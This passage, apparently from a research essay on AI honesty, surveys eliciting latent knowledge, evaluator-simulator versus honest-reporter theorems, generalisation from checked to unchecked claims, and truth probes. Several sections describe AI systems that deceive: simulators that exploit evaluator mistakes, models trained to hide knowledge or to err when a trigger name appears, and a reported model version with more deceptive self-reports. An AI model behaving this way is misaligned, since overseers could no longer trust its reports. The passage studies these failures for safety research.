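| Fails only if two customers pay in the same microsecond | No | Incorrect | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |
| Finds leap years by an odd-looking but valid rule | No | Correct | Incorrect | Correct | Incorrect |

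Both models score four out of four in training, and they would still be tied after a thousand more snippets that the engineer judges correctly. The honest reporter answers correctly on the last two snippets, while the simulator gets both wrong. But if the engineer marked those snippets too, the simulator would get full marks and the honest reporter none, because the engineer misjudges both.

### What the theorems take for granted

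Under Theorem 5.2, developers may get the simulator, but the theorem doesn't give a probability. Friedl and colleagues call a training method indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. If a method is indifferent between all robustly capable systems, the conclusion follows almost at once, because the developers can't rule out any of them, including the simulator. In their abstract, Friedl and colleagues claim more broadly that no training method based only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest system. The theorem doesn't cover a method that the developers have good reason to think favours honesty, but it shows that they can't get such a reason from the training scores, even if every score is correct.

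Developers might find another way to predict the system's answers from its behaviour. Richens and Everitt's result helps somewhat, because it shows that a system that performs well under enough different conditions must have learned how its environment works. But the result takes the system's goal as given. In the code example, both models might understand the payment bug equally well and still label it differently. In 2025, Alexis Bellot, Richens and Everitt derived limits on what observers can predict about a system in unfamiliar conditions. According to Friedl and colleagues, that work covers systems that have learned a substitute for the intended goal, but only if the substitute stays correlated with the intended goal when conditions change. Agreement with an evaluator is one such substitute, and it may lose that correlation exactly where the evaluator starts to make mistakes.

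The theorems also assume that the developers and the system share one set of variables, so that every question refers to something in the system's picture of the world. This assumption may understate the problem. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who blame flu on miasma, or bad air, asking questions of an AI system that explains it by viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party and people ask whether there was miasma, the helpful answer is probably yes, because whatever they have been calling miasma did cause the illness. If someone poisoned the guests, the answer should be no. A system could understand both cases perfectly and still have no single belief that matches the question. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that honesty may be hard even to define in such a case.

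The theorem, however, covers only evidence from behaviour. The two models in the table reach their answers by different computations, so a developer who could read those computations would have additional evidence.

Theorem 5.1 doesn't assume indifference, and its description of the evaluator is realistic, since people who label training data surely make some predictable mistakes. But it does assume that the system earns the highest possible reward and therefore exploits every such mistake. A model that earns less could remain honest because it never learned the pattern in these mistakes, or because something else in its training outweighed the small gain from exploiting them.

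### Is honesty or simulation easier to learn?

Gradient descent, which adjusts a network in small steps to improve its score, reaches some solutions more easily than others, and developers can add preferences of their own. Optimists expect this to help honesty, because the vault's predictor has already worked out where the diamond is. An honest reporter only has to translate, while a simulator needs a model of what people believe and how they draw conclusions. In *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano reports that a large fraction of the optimistic machine-learning researchers he has spoken to expect some strategy to make capable models generalise towards honest reporting. He doesn't offer this as evidence that they are right.

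He also sees reason for doubt because a system whose main task already involves predicting people could reuse that machinery to answer questions, but might have to build new machinery to put its own knowledge into words. This seems especially relevant to language models because they are pre-trained on human writing.

Even without such machinery, honesty might not be the simpler rule. In *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano considers a system that must translate its own picture of the world into a human one. The simplest way might be to generate observations, such as a video, and then infer what, in human terms, could have produced them. The system would then give a wrong answer whenever the video was misleading, even if its own picture of the world contained the truth.

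Developers could try to make training favor the honest reporter over the simulator by adding a penalty to the training score. With perfect labels, the two make equally few errors, so training should prefer whichever has the smaller penalty. If the labels contain learnable mistakes, the honest reporter loses points for disagreeing with them, so training should prefer it only if its penalty is smaller than the simulator's by more than that loss. Christiano and colleagues consider several possible penalties and look for a counterexample to each.

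A penalty on complexity should favour honesty if translating what the predictor represents takes a shorter description than simulating a person. But the translation may get longer as the predictor grows, while the simulation stays the same size. Suppose simulating a person takes 1,000 units of description. Translating from a predictor that represents the world as solid objects might take 200. If a larger predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, identifying a person in the room might take 2,000, and the penalty would then select the simulator. Christiano and colleagues concede that the physics example is not very realistic, but they think the general worry still applies to existing networks, whose inner workings are already hard to translate.

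A penalty on computing time is meant to favor the honest reporter for a different reason. The honest reporter can reuse the predictor's work, while the simulator has to reason from the video to a human conclusion from scratch. But if the predictor has 10 trillion variables, even looking up the relevant ones may take a lot of computing time, while simulating human reasoning takes no longer than before. Christiano and colleagues regard this counterexample as less conclusive, because developers might be able to find training questions so hard that the simulator always needs more time.

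They also consider penalising a reporter for answering only after the predictor has finished its video. The predictor must determine that a robber takes the diamond before it can generate the later pictures, so an honest reporter could often answer sooner. But a careful robber might tamper with the camera first, then steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the robber controls the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the robber will take it is still uncertain. A reporter that only predicts what people will believe can then answer before an honest one.

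Another idea is to compare answers across cases. If two plans are almost identical but the tampering is visible in only one, a reporter that mentions it only there looks suspicious. A dishonest reporter could learn to give consistent answers, but Christiano and colleagues call their argument for this "very far from watertight", since staying consistent might take more computation than answering honestly. Later counterexamples in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* include a simulator so scrambled that having it doesn't make people easier to predict. This defeats proposals that identify a simulator by its usefulness for predicting people.

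These counterexamples are more useful as warnings than as predictions. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails, because they fear that methods suited to today's models will fail as models become more capable. A penalty they reject might still work on every model anyone builds. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists even for the worst case at perhaps 50%. The arguments about simplicity don't determine which rule ordinary training produces. Finding out will take experiments, some of which Christiano has proposed.

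### When the evaluator sees only text

More recently, Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, claimed to prove that a supervisor who sees only a model's text and can do only a limited amount of checking cannot verify the model's honesty.

They call a model "epistemically honest" if it very probably answers correctly when a question has a verifiable answer and very probably declines when it has none. This definition is unusual because it doesn't mention belief. A model that sincerely but wrongly believes in a nonexistent study would fail this test, although it would be honest in the ordinary sense.

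In their first theorem, someone asks a model what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. The model should report the conclusion if the study exists and decline if it doesn't. If the model sees only the question, it must respond with the same probabilities in both cases. To be 90% reliable in each, it would have to give the right conclusion with a probability of at least 90% and decline with a probability of at least 90%, but the two can't add up to more than 100%.

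The arithmetic is right, but the theorem assumes that the model is the same whether or not the study exists. If the study exists, the model may have been trained on it and so may respond differently from a model trained without it. The result therefore applies only to facts that have not affected the model or its input, and it reflects a limit on the information available to the model more than a limit on what a supervisor can verify.

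The second theorem allows the model to look up documents but limits the supervisor's budget. Suppose the model gives a plausible summary of a study, and checking whether the study exists would exceed that budget. Whether or not the study exists, the supervisor sees the same question, the same answer and no result from a check, so it must give the same reward. Mason and Anand conclude that no learning method that relies on such rewards can teach the model to answer when the study exists and decline when it doesn't. Adding more supervisors doesn't help if each sees only what the previous one passed on.

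This describes direct feedback on the 160 unchecked claims well, but the formal model leaves out several things real supervisors can do. It doesn't let them ask follow-up questions, so it excludes comparing answers given under pressure with neutral answers, although that test uses only text. Mason and Anand also restrict their claims to checks after deployment, which fits awkwardly with a theorem about learning. They had a computer check the proofs, but they acknowledge that this confirms only that the conclusions follow from the definitions. They also acknowledge that their argument linking the definitions to real language models is informal.

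Their experiments suggest that text is more informative than one might expect from the theorems. In four small models, stated confidence predicted accuracy worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.28 to 0.36, because the models tended to be most confident when they were making things up. A supervisor who knew this could reverse the scores and get 0.64 to 0.72. Entropy, which measures how uncertain the model was about each next word, did somewhat better at 0.757, but on citations its relationship to accuracy was reversed, because the models invented references more confidently than they recalled real ones.

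Mason and Anand also measured how much a supervisor gains by choosing which answers to check. Without any checks, the models responded correctly 75.8% of the time. Checking 30% of the answers and replacing fabricated ones with an admission of ignorance raised this to 87.6% when the supervisor chose answers by length, and to 90.2% when it chose them by entropy. Neither method guarantees that a particular unchecked answer is genuine, but both show that fabricated and genuine answers often look different.

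The second theorem also doesn't account for what the model might learn from other questions. A supervisor could reward it for declining to summarise a thousand nonexistent studies that are easy to look up. If the model learned from this to decline whenever its documents didn't support an answer, it might also decline in the Yamamoto case, although nobody had given it feedback on that question. Or it might learn to decline only when it expected that the supervisor could look the study up.

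## What has to carry over from checked claims to unchecked ones?

Experimenters can test whether honesty carries over to questions without feedback by keeping some known answers out of training. Christiano proposed such an experiment in 2021.

He starts with a language model like GPT-3 that has learned to predict both English and French text but has seen few translations. Its developers, who don't speak French, want to ask it questions in English about the grammar of French sentences, the definitions of words in them (such as whether *défendre* means "defend" or "forbid" in a given sentence) and their tone. The developers can look up grammar in a textbook and words in a dictionary, but they can't judge tone beyond the literal meaning of the words. So they fine-tune the model until it answers well on grammar and definitions, and then they ask it about tone.

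| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses this knowledge to predict text | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Answers questions about it accurately | ✓ | ✓ | ? |

A tick means training has directly favoured using that knowledge in that way. Pre-training accounts for the top row, since a model that mistakes an angry letter for a sad one will predict the next sentence badly. Fine-tuning accounts for the two ticks below. No training has favoured accurate answers about tone, and Christiano asks whether a model trained for the uses in the other five cells will give them anyway.

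Suppose a character in a French story drops a vase and another says "*Bravo, quel génie!*" An honest reporter that had recognized the sarcasm would call the remark mocking. An evaluator simulator would call it admiring, because that is the answer the developers would reach with their dictionary.

In the experiment, bilingual speakers can mark the answers about tone, but they take no part in the training. This makes tone a held-out category, meaning a kind of question that the experimenters keep out of training although they know the answers. Tone may be harder than grammar, so comparing the two scores would be misleading. Christiano suggests comparing two models on the same category, one trained on it and one not.

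### Knowing and telling

If the model calls the remark admiring, it may have missed the sarcasm, in which case its capability in French did not carry over to tone. Or it may have recognized the sarcasm but not reported it. Christiano describes this second case as a question of whether the *motive* carries over, meaning whether training that made the model report what it knows about grammar also makes it report what it knows about tone.

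The top row of the grid helps separate these explanations. Experimenters could give the model the story up to and including the remark and let it continue. If the person who dropped the vase blushes and apologises in the continuation, the model has probably registered the sarcasm, so a wrong answer about tone is a failure to report it. If the continuation misses the sarcasm too, the wrong answer is not evidence about the model's honesty either way.

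A third possibility is that the model has registered the sarcasm but doesn't understand what English speakers mean by "tone" or how to describe it. This is one reason Christiano would also train the model to give at least plausible answers in the held-out category.

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies*, offer a way to measure how much of a model's capability the training draws out. They fine-tune a reward model on one kind of question, then measure how often it picks the better of two responses to another kind (*S*). To estimate what it could do, they fine-tune it on the second kind directly and measure its accuracy *T*. They also measure its accuracy *Z* before any fine-tuning. Then

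$$\text{elicitation}=\frac{S}{T}, \qquad \text{differential elicitation}=\frac{S-Z}{T}$$

If *S* is 72%, *T* is 90% and *Z* is 63%, elicitation is 80%, but differential elicitation is only 10% because the model could already achieve most of that performance before the fine-tuning. Elicitation alone can make a model look much better than it is. Choosing between two responses by coin flip gives an *S* of 50%, which is an elicitation of 56% with the same *T*.

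*T* is also an imperfect measure of capability. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning on the second kind of question might teach the model new facts and skills. Part of the gap between *S* and *T* would then come from what the model learned during fine-tuning, rather than from knowledge it already had but failed to report.

Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result in the French experiment at about 50%. A reader who replied thought a negative result was more than 80% likely, partly because they would count the result as negative if even a substantial minority of the answers were plausible but wrong. Christiano also sets a demanding standard for a method that would keep working on much more capable systems, requiring the answers to reflect everything the system knows.

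A negative result wouldn't show that the model had learned to tell people what they want to hear, because honesty could fail to carry over for more mundane reasons. Christiano didn't expect a model like GPT-3 to have learned this. If existing models did well, he would conclude that learning to please the evaluator was the main remaining reason for pessimism. If they did badly, he would be sceptical that greater intelligence alone would fix the problem, because the experiment uses knowledge that the model already has.

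### Why three to five categories

Machine learning usually works best with a large variety of similar training examples. If the developers trained on 999 categories and held out one, some of the 999 would probably resemble it closely. A model that had learned to describe the tone of emails, postcards and speeches could easily do the same for letters.

Christiano prefers three to five categories because he thinks the real problem involves only a few large jumps. People can answer some questions quickly and others with careful thought. On a third kind, careful people make mistakes that a very thorough analysis would catch, and on a fourth, people never get the right answer. For the battery engineers, the first three kinds might be questions they could settle by looking up a cited paper, redoing a calculation, or spending months on a derivation, and the fourth might be questions that depend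 on a derivation no human could follow. The engineers could train and test the assistant on the first three kinds, but they would have to make the jump to the fourth without a check.

A few categories can still contain a lot of variety. For example, experimenters could train a model on French texts up to an eighth-grade reading level, test it on college-level texts, and see whether a wider range of questions about the easier texts improves the result. However, each experiment produces few results. With three categories, experimenters can hold out each in turn, but they get only three examples of generalization to a new category.

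### Five steps from the checked claims to the rest

Claims about French tone differ from claims about French grammar mainly in subject. The battery report's unchecked claims differ from its checked ones in several other ways, and each difference requires its own assumption.

| What changes | A claim that depends on it | What the engineers have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions to hard ones | "This 300-page derivation of the reaction rate has no gap." | The assistant gives its own best guess even when people could not work out the answer |
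| One subject to another | "None of the 9,000 patents in this field covers the process." | Its honesty about chemistry comes from a general tendency that also covers patents |
| No pressure to strong pressure | "The cells will keep 80% of their capacity for ten years." | A stronger reason to lie does not change its answer |
| Facts about the world to facts about the model | "The client's preference did not affect my recommendation." | It can tell what influenced it, and reports this as honestly as it reports other facts |
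| One model version to the next | "The electrolyte's price will halve within five years," from a newly updated assistant | The update did not make it less honest |

*Easy to hard.* *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) singles out the step from easy questions to hard ones, along with the step between subjects, because of concern about AI systems that know or understand things that people don't. A useful test needs questions that are hard for the evaluators but not for the model. If the assistant can't follow the derivation either, it could approve a faulty proof by honest mistake.

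*One subject to another.* Whether honesty carries over from checked claims to unchecked ones may depend less on their subject than on the kind of lie. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth, including definitions, logic and ethics. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others but did little better than chance when a model changed its answer to agree with the user. These results show how models represent truth, so they are only indirect evidence about whether models tell the truth.

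Honesty has to carry over from claims made under no pressure to claims made under strong pressure. The engineers can easily check how many cells the 2019 trial used, but the assistant has little reason to lie about that. It may have more reason to lie about the ten-year claim if the client has already announced the switch. When Ren and colleagues put models under pressure, no model in their main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases.

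To isolate this step, experimenters have to hold the facts fixed and vary only the pressure. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) does this for statistical analysis. The experiment gave a model four summaries of results, each with four instructions, and repeated every combination 30 times. One instruction asked for complete honesty, another for an exhaustive search for reasons to accept the findings, and a third for reasons to reject them. If the model's descriptions of the same results differ consistently between instructions across the 30 runs, the instruction is the likely cause.

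The French experiment doesn't test whether a model that is truthful about the world is also truthful about itself. In *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano says he wants the AI to tell him what it knows about the world and isn't asking it to explain its decisions. A model could therefore describe French tone perfectly and still be wrong about why it recommended an electrolyte.

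*One version to the next.* In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, internal tests found that the model had become better at complex tasks but less reliable in explaining what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, writes that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. A customer who had checked the older model's reports about its own work would have been wrong to trust the newer model's reports on that basis.

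More capable models aren't reliably more honest either. *K-Bench* (2026), a test based on real scientific requests, flagged overclaiming in 9.7% of assessments of one GPT-5.6 model and 32.6% of assessments of Claude Opus 5, although the two models' overall scores were almost the same.

Many of the important claims require several steps at once. The claim about the client's preference concerns the model itself, and the assistant may also be under pressure to deny any influence. If the engineers were 90% confident in each step and the steps were independent, they could be only 81% confident in two together and 59% in all five. The steps probably aren't independent, since an assistant that generally reports its best guess would do better on most of them. But a model might pass a test of hard questions and a test of pressure and still lie when a hard question comes with pressure, which testing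 the steps separately wouldn't reveal.

### Someone has to know the answers

Experimenters can score a held-out category only if someone knows the answers. Bilingual speakers can mark the answers about tone, so tone is uncheckable only because the experimenters have agreed not to use those speakers in training. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) point out the same limit in their own tests of methods for tasks beyond human ability. They score the methods against correct answers that would not exist for the real tasks. If a method failed on a real task, people might not notice.

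The held-out category therefore stands in for the unchecked claims. Clymer and colleagues compare such tests to putting aircraft parts in a wind tunnel before anyone flies them. They built 69 pairs of training and test sets, reasoning that a model which carries a skill over from simple maths to university maths is more likely to carry it over to something harder still. But aircraft engineers know how the forces on a scale model relate to those on a full-sized wing, and nobody knows of a similar law relating honesty on checked claims to honesty on unchecked ones.

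Stand-ins are still useful because they can expose failures that ordinary tests miss. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), probes averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on new types. Testing only on the original type would have missed this drop.

A good score on a stand-in is harder to interpret, because the model may not have learned a general rule for recognising good answers. Clymer and colleagues fine-tuned a model to judge answers about Python programming and found that it was 84% accurate on US history. But their models often failed on more carefully designed examples, such as prompts that offered $100 for a wrong answer. The models seemed to prefer responses that resembled ordinary internet text, which partly explained why they did well on subjects like history.

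Christiano accepts that the gap between grammar and tone may not resemble the gap between questions that people can and can't answer. He suggests varying the gap to learn what determines whether honesty carries over, then asking whether human ignorance has a separate effect. For instance, experimenters could train a model on German and Spanish and test it on French, or on technical French that most bilingual speakers don't know.

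### What the model has already read

Christiano's biggest concern about the French experiment is that the model was probably trained on many honest answers to similar questions. Textbooks and language forums contain many explanations of French sentences, and few of them were made up to sound convincing. Fine-tuning might only have to bring out a way of writing the model had already learned, which would make honesty look easier to learn than it is. This advantage would disappear on questions that no human can answer, because nobody has written honest answers to them.

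*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) raises the same concern about its own experiments and calls it "pretraining leakage". The experiments tested GPT-4-series models on questions that included simple science, and similar questions very likely appeared in the models' pretraining text. But the knowledge that matters most in future systems may never have appeared in their training text.

Christiano's remedy is to use a domain missing from the pre-training text. Developers could train a model to play the computer game StarCraft without showing it anything people have written about the game. They could then teach it to answer some kinds of questions about its matches and hold out others. The model would know a lot about StarCraft from playing, but it would have no human explanations to imitate.

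*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* includes a simple experiment along these lines with images. The researchers took a vision model that had learned from pictures without labels and trained it on labels from AlexNet, an older and less accurate image classifier. The vision model became significantly more accurate than AlexNet, so training can draw out knowledge that a model has never seen expressed in words. But the model had no prior practice predicting AlexNet's labels. The researchers warn that future models, which will have practice predicting people, may imitate their supervisors more readily.

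The StarCraft experiment would avoid the leak but make failures harder to interpret. A model that has never read about the game may not know what a player means by a "threat", even if it responds to threats well. If it answered questions about threats badly, the experimenters would have to find out whether honesty had failed to carry over or the model lacked the vocabulary.

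## Do correct answers on easy questions carry over to hard ones?

Easy-to-hard generalisation means that behaviour a model learns on questions people can answer carries over to questions they cannot. Science questions are convenient for measuring this because schools sort them by grade. Experimenters train a model on questions for younger pupils, then test it on college questions and mark its answers with a key kept out of training. The college questions stand in for questions that nobody can answer.

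The test score measures accuracy, but the battery engineers want to know whether the assistant says what it believes. Accuracy is evidence of honesty only if a model that did not report its beliefs would have scored lower, which depends on how the experimenters set up the training.

### Training on correct answers to easy questions

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, ran this experiment with arithmetic word problems, school science, science and mathematics at high-school and college level, and trivia that requires combining several facts. They defined difficulty in seven ways, including school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. Easy word problems took two or three steps, and hard ones took six to eleven. Their main model was Meta's open 70-billion-parameter Llama-2. In the simplest version, they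 left the model unchanged and put eight or ten solved examples before each test question.

They measured accuracy on the hard questions after easy examples (*E*), after hard examples (*H*) and with no examples at all (*U*). The share of the benefit that easy examples provide is then

$$\text{supervision gap recovered}=\frac{E-U}{H-U}$$

If the model gets 50% of the hard questions right with no examples, 60% with hard examples and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples recover 80% of the gain from hard examples. The model would still get 42% of the hard questions wrong, so a high recovery doesn't mean high accuracy. Hase and colleagues usually found a recovery of between 70% and 100%, but it fell when the difference in difficulty was larger. On college questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

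Training on easy questions can even work better than training on hard ones if people label hard questions less reliably. Hase and colleagues simulated this by corrupting training labels, with twice the error rate on hard questions. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, models trained on easy questions did better on hard questions than models trained on hard ones.

Ten examples are too few to teach college physics, so the model must already have learned most of what it needed. Hase and colleagues think the examples drew out this knowledge, perhaps by prompting the model to use a general representation of what is true. They acknowledge that some of the test questions may have been in the pre-training data, in which case the model could have been reproducing memorized answers.

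These results count against one kind of failure, in which a model that has seen only third-grade answers goes on to answer like a third-grader. But they do little to distinguish an honest reporter from an evaluator simulator. The people who wrote the answer keys could answer the college questions too, so a model that simulated them would have scored the same as one that gave its own best guess. The corrupted labels don't help either, because a simulator can't predict random errors.

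### Training on a weaker model's mistakes

The supervisor does make systematic mistakes in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the OpenAI experiments with GPT-4-series models. The researchers trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new questions, errors included. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. To estimate what the student could have achieved, they trained another copy of it on correct answers and called its accuracy the ceiling. Their measure is

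$$\text{performance gap recovered}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. The student would recover none of the gap if it copied its supervisor perfectly, and all of it if it always gave the best answer it could. An evaluator simulator and an honest reporter would therefore get different scores, so this experiment is more informative about honesty.

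Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but by very different amounts. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest supervisors but sometimes more than 40% from supervisors closer to their own size. They usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Developers train reward models on this last task, so the poor result matters for anyone who hopes to train honesty with human ratings.

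The students also seem to have copied some mistakes. In many cases, they agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. On yes-or-no questions, that can happen only if the two share some errors, although some of these may have been on questions that both found hard. Larger students shared fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, which surprised the researchers. That result is encouraging, but these students, like the vision model trained on AlexNet's labels, had no earlier practice at predicting their supervisor.

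Training longer on the supervisor's labels sometimes made the student less accurate. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the preference task rose at first, then fell before it had gone through the training data once. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap on that task and 15 on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires the correct answers. This pattern fits the theorem by Friedl and colleagues about learnable mistakes. The students may have done better than their supervisors partly because their training stopped well short of the highest possible reward.

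The researchers' best remedy on the language tasks was to train the student partly on its own opinion. For each question, they mixed the supervisor's label with the student's current verdict, rounded to 0 for "false" or 1 for "true":

$$\text{target}=(1-\alpha)\times\text{supervisor's label}+\alpha\times\text{student's verdict}$$

For the largest students, the weight on the student's own answer, α, rose to 0.75. If the supervisor gives a statement a 20% chance of being true and the student leans towards "true", the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.80, so training pushes the student towards its own answer. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method is fairly close to training a model to stand by its best guess when its evaluator disagrees. But it reinforces whatever the student leans towards, so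 I expect it to help only where the student is already more reliable than the supervisor.

Later theory points to similar limits. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's errors and concludes that the supervisor must generalise well and be well calibrated, for example by being right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. For the engineers, calibration would mean passing on their doubts about a claim along with their verdict. The paper also warns against training the student too long on the supervisor's labels.

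### How a truth probe works

A model may hold information that its answers don't reveal. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) created clear cases of this by training models to act on a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. Some researchers therefore use probes to try to read what a model represents as true directly from its activations.

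Suppose a researcher wants to build a probe from statements about cities. She starts with pairs such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Australia", labels each statement true or false, and runs them all through the model. At one of the model's layers, the successive stages of its computation, she records the activations at the end of each statement. She then looks for a set of weights *w* that turns those activations *h* into a probability that the statement is true:

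$$p(\text{true})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot(h-\mu)}}$$

Here μ is the average of the activations over all the training statements. In a toy model with only two activations, the true statement might produce (5, 2) and the false one (1, 2). The average is (3, 2), and subtracting it leaves (2, 0) and (−2, 0). With weights of (1, 0), the probe gives the true statement an 88% probability of being true and the false one 12%. In a real model, *h* contains thousands of numbers. Researchers call *w* a truth direction because moving the activations along it raises the probe's estimate that the statement is true.

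To measure transfer, the researcher keeps *w* fixed and applies it to another task, such as arithmetic. A high AUROC means the weights that separate true from false statements about cities also separate correct sums from incorrect ones, while an AUROC near 0 means they rank incorrect sums above correct ones. Neither result shows what the model would say if asked about the sums.

### Which tasks transfer

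Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured transfer between tasks of increasing difficulty. Their factual tasks started with single facts about cities, then moved to negations, pairs of facts, and finally statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of these cities are in Germany" followed by a list. Their arithmetic tasks used one, two or three operations.

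Probes trained on single facts transferred well to negated statements and pairs of facts, but only from the middle layers onwards. In some earlier layers, the same probes scored close to 0 on negated statements. A probe that had learned only whether the city and the country belong together would make exactly this mistake, since "Paris is not in Australia" is true and mentions a mismatched pair. Arithmetic probes worked well on simple facts too, but transfer to tasks with more steps was poor. These results are for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters:

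| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sums with one operation | Statements about one or two cities | 0.96 |
| Sums with two operations | Sums with three operations | Below 0.65 |
| Lists of two cities | Lists of five cities | 0.57 |
| Lists of five cities | Other lists of five cities | 0.82 |

The last two rows show that the model's activations contained a usable signal for lists of five cities, but the probe trained on lists of two cities missed most of it. The signal was also weaker for longer lists. When Poulis and colleagues trained and tested probes on lists of the same length, the AUROC fell from almost 1.0 for two cities to about 0.8 for three, then hardly changed for four or five. The model may be able to compare two facts without counting, but it probably has to keep count when there are three.

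The wording of the prompt also affects the truth directions. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, the directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those found without this wording. Directions transferred better from arithmetic to simple facts, but still transferred poorly to the harder factual tasks.

If the same pattern holds for the assistant, a probe trained on the engineers' simple claims would be least reliable on claims that combine many separate judgements, such as "None of the 9,000 patents in this field covers the process". But a failed probe isn't evidence that the assistant is dishonest. Poulis and colleagues recorded activations only at the end of each statement, so the models had no chance to count the cities by writing out their reasoning. They also didn't compare the probes with the models' own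 answers, and they tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

### Statements the model has no view on

A probe that can output only "true" or "false" must label a statement one or the other even when the model has no information about it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that this confuses ignorance with belief. They argue that a statement is true for a model if the model's knowledge sufficiently supports it, false if that knowledge sufficiently supports the opposite, and neither otherwise.

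Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested probes on 16 open models, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Some statements were about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Ordinary two-way probes often classified these confidently as true or false. Adding a statistical procedure that let the probes abstain didn't solve the problem. A probe that learns separate directions for "true", "false" and "neither" did better. The directions it found for "true" and "false" were not simply opposites, although a two-way probe assumes they are.

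The objection matters for honesty because researchers who ignore it might see lies where there are none. Suppose the assistant has never come across a particular supplier and guesses that its plant is in Hungary. If a two-way probe labels the statement false, the engineers might conclude that the assistant is lying, although it has no belief to contradict. The probe's training labels can have a related problem. A researcher can look at a map and label "Bissau is in Congo" false, but if the model has never learned where Bissau is, that label reflects only the researcher's knowledge.

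Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested whether models use these directions when they generate text, which Herrmann and Levinstein require of any representation they would call a belief. The test shifted a model's activations along a probe's direction just before the word that completes a statement, then compared the effect on the correct word with the effect on a random one. For Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own probe, the effect on the correct word was larger by about 0.44 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 for a common two-way probe. Another two-way probe reached 0.41 but did poorly on new subjects, so a direction can influence what a model writes without being a general signal of truth.

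It's less clear that the "neither" signal represents ignorance. The probe may partly be detecting how unusual the invented names look. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their made-up statements need further validation as stand-ins for what a model doesn't know.

### Hallucination detectors on new data

Researchers also train detectors to recognise hallucinations, which are fluent but false or unsupported statements by language models. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found that much of the apparent success of several of these detectors came from an accidental feature of the test data.

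The test set, RAGTruth, contains three kinds of task: answering questions, summarising documents and turning structured data into prose. One Llama model hallucinated in 86% of its responses on the data task but in about half of its responses on the others. Dubanowska and colleagues therefore tried a rule that flags every response on the data task and nothing else. It scored an AUROC of 0.71 without using the content of the responses, while the leading detector, which uses the model's internal computations, scored between 0.73 and 0.75. On the data task alone, one version of that detector scored 0.40, which is worse than chance.

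Five detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth fell to overall scores between 0.48 and 0.55 when tested on another set of questions, SQuAD. They had probably learned features of the original data that were useless on the new set. The engineers could have the same problem with their 40 checkable claims. If most of the false ones involve calculations, a detector trained on the 40 might learn to flag calculations, and it would look accurate until the engineers used it on claims with a different pattern of errors.

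Even a hallucination detector that transferred perfectly from easy questions to hard ones would measure truthfulness rather than honesty, because a model's false answer can match what the model represents as true. To find dishonesty, researchers need cases where the two differ.

### When the answer and the signal disagree

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, created such cases on purpose. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name is Bob. On the addition task, for example, a model given Bob's name labels a sum true only if its first digit is one too high, so it labels 37 + 15 = 62 true and 37 + 15 = 52 false. They made 96 of these "quirky" models by fine-tuning eight base models on each of 12 tasks.

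The researchers trained their probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest ones. This imitates a situation in which people can check the answers to easy questions, and the model starts to give wrong answers to questions people can't check. The most successful method used contrast pairs. The researchers made two copies of each question, added "True" to one and "False" to the other, and trained a probe on the activations from both.

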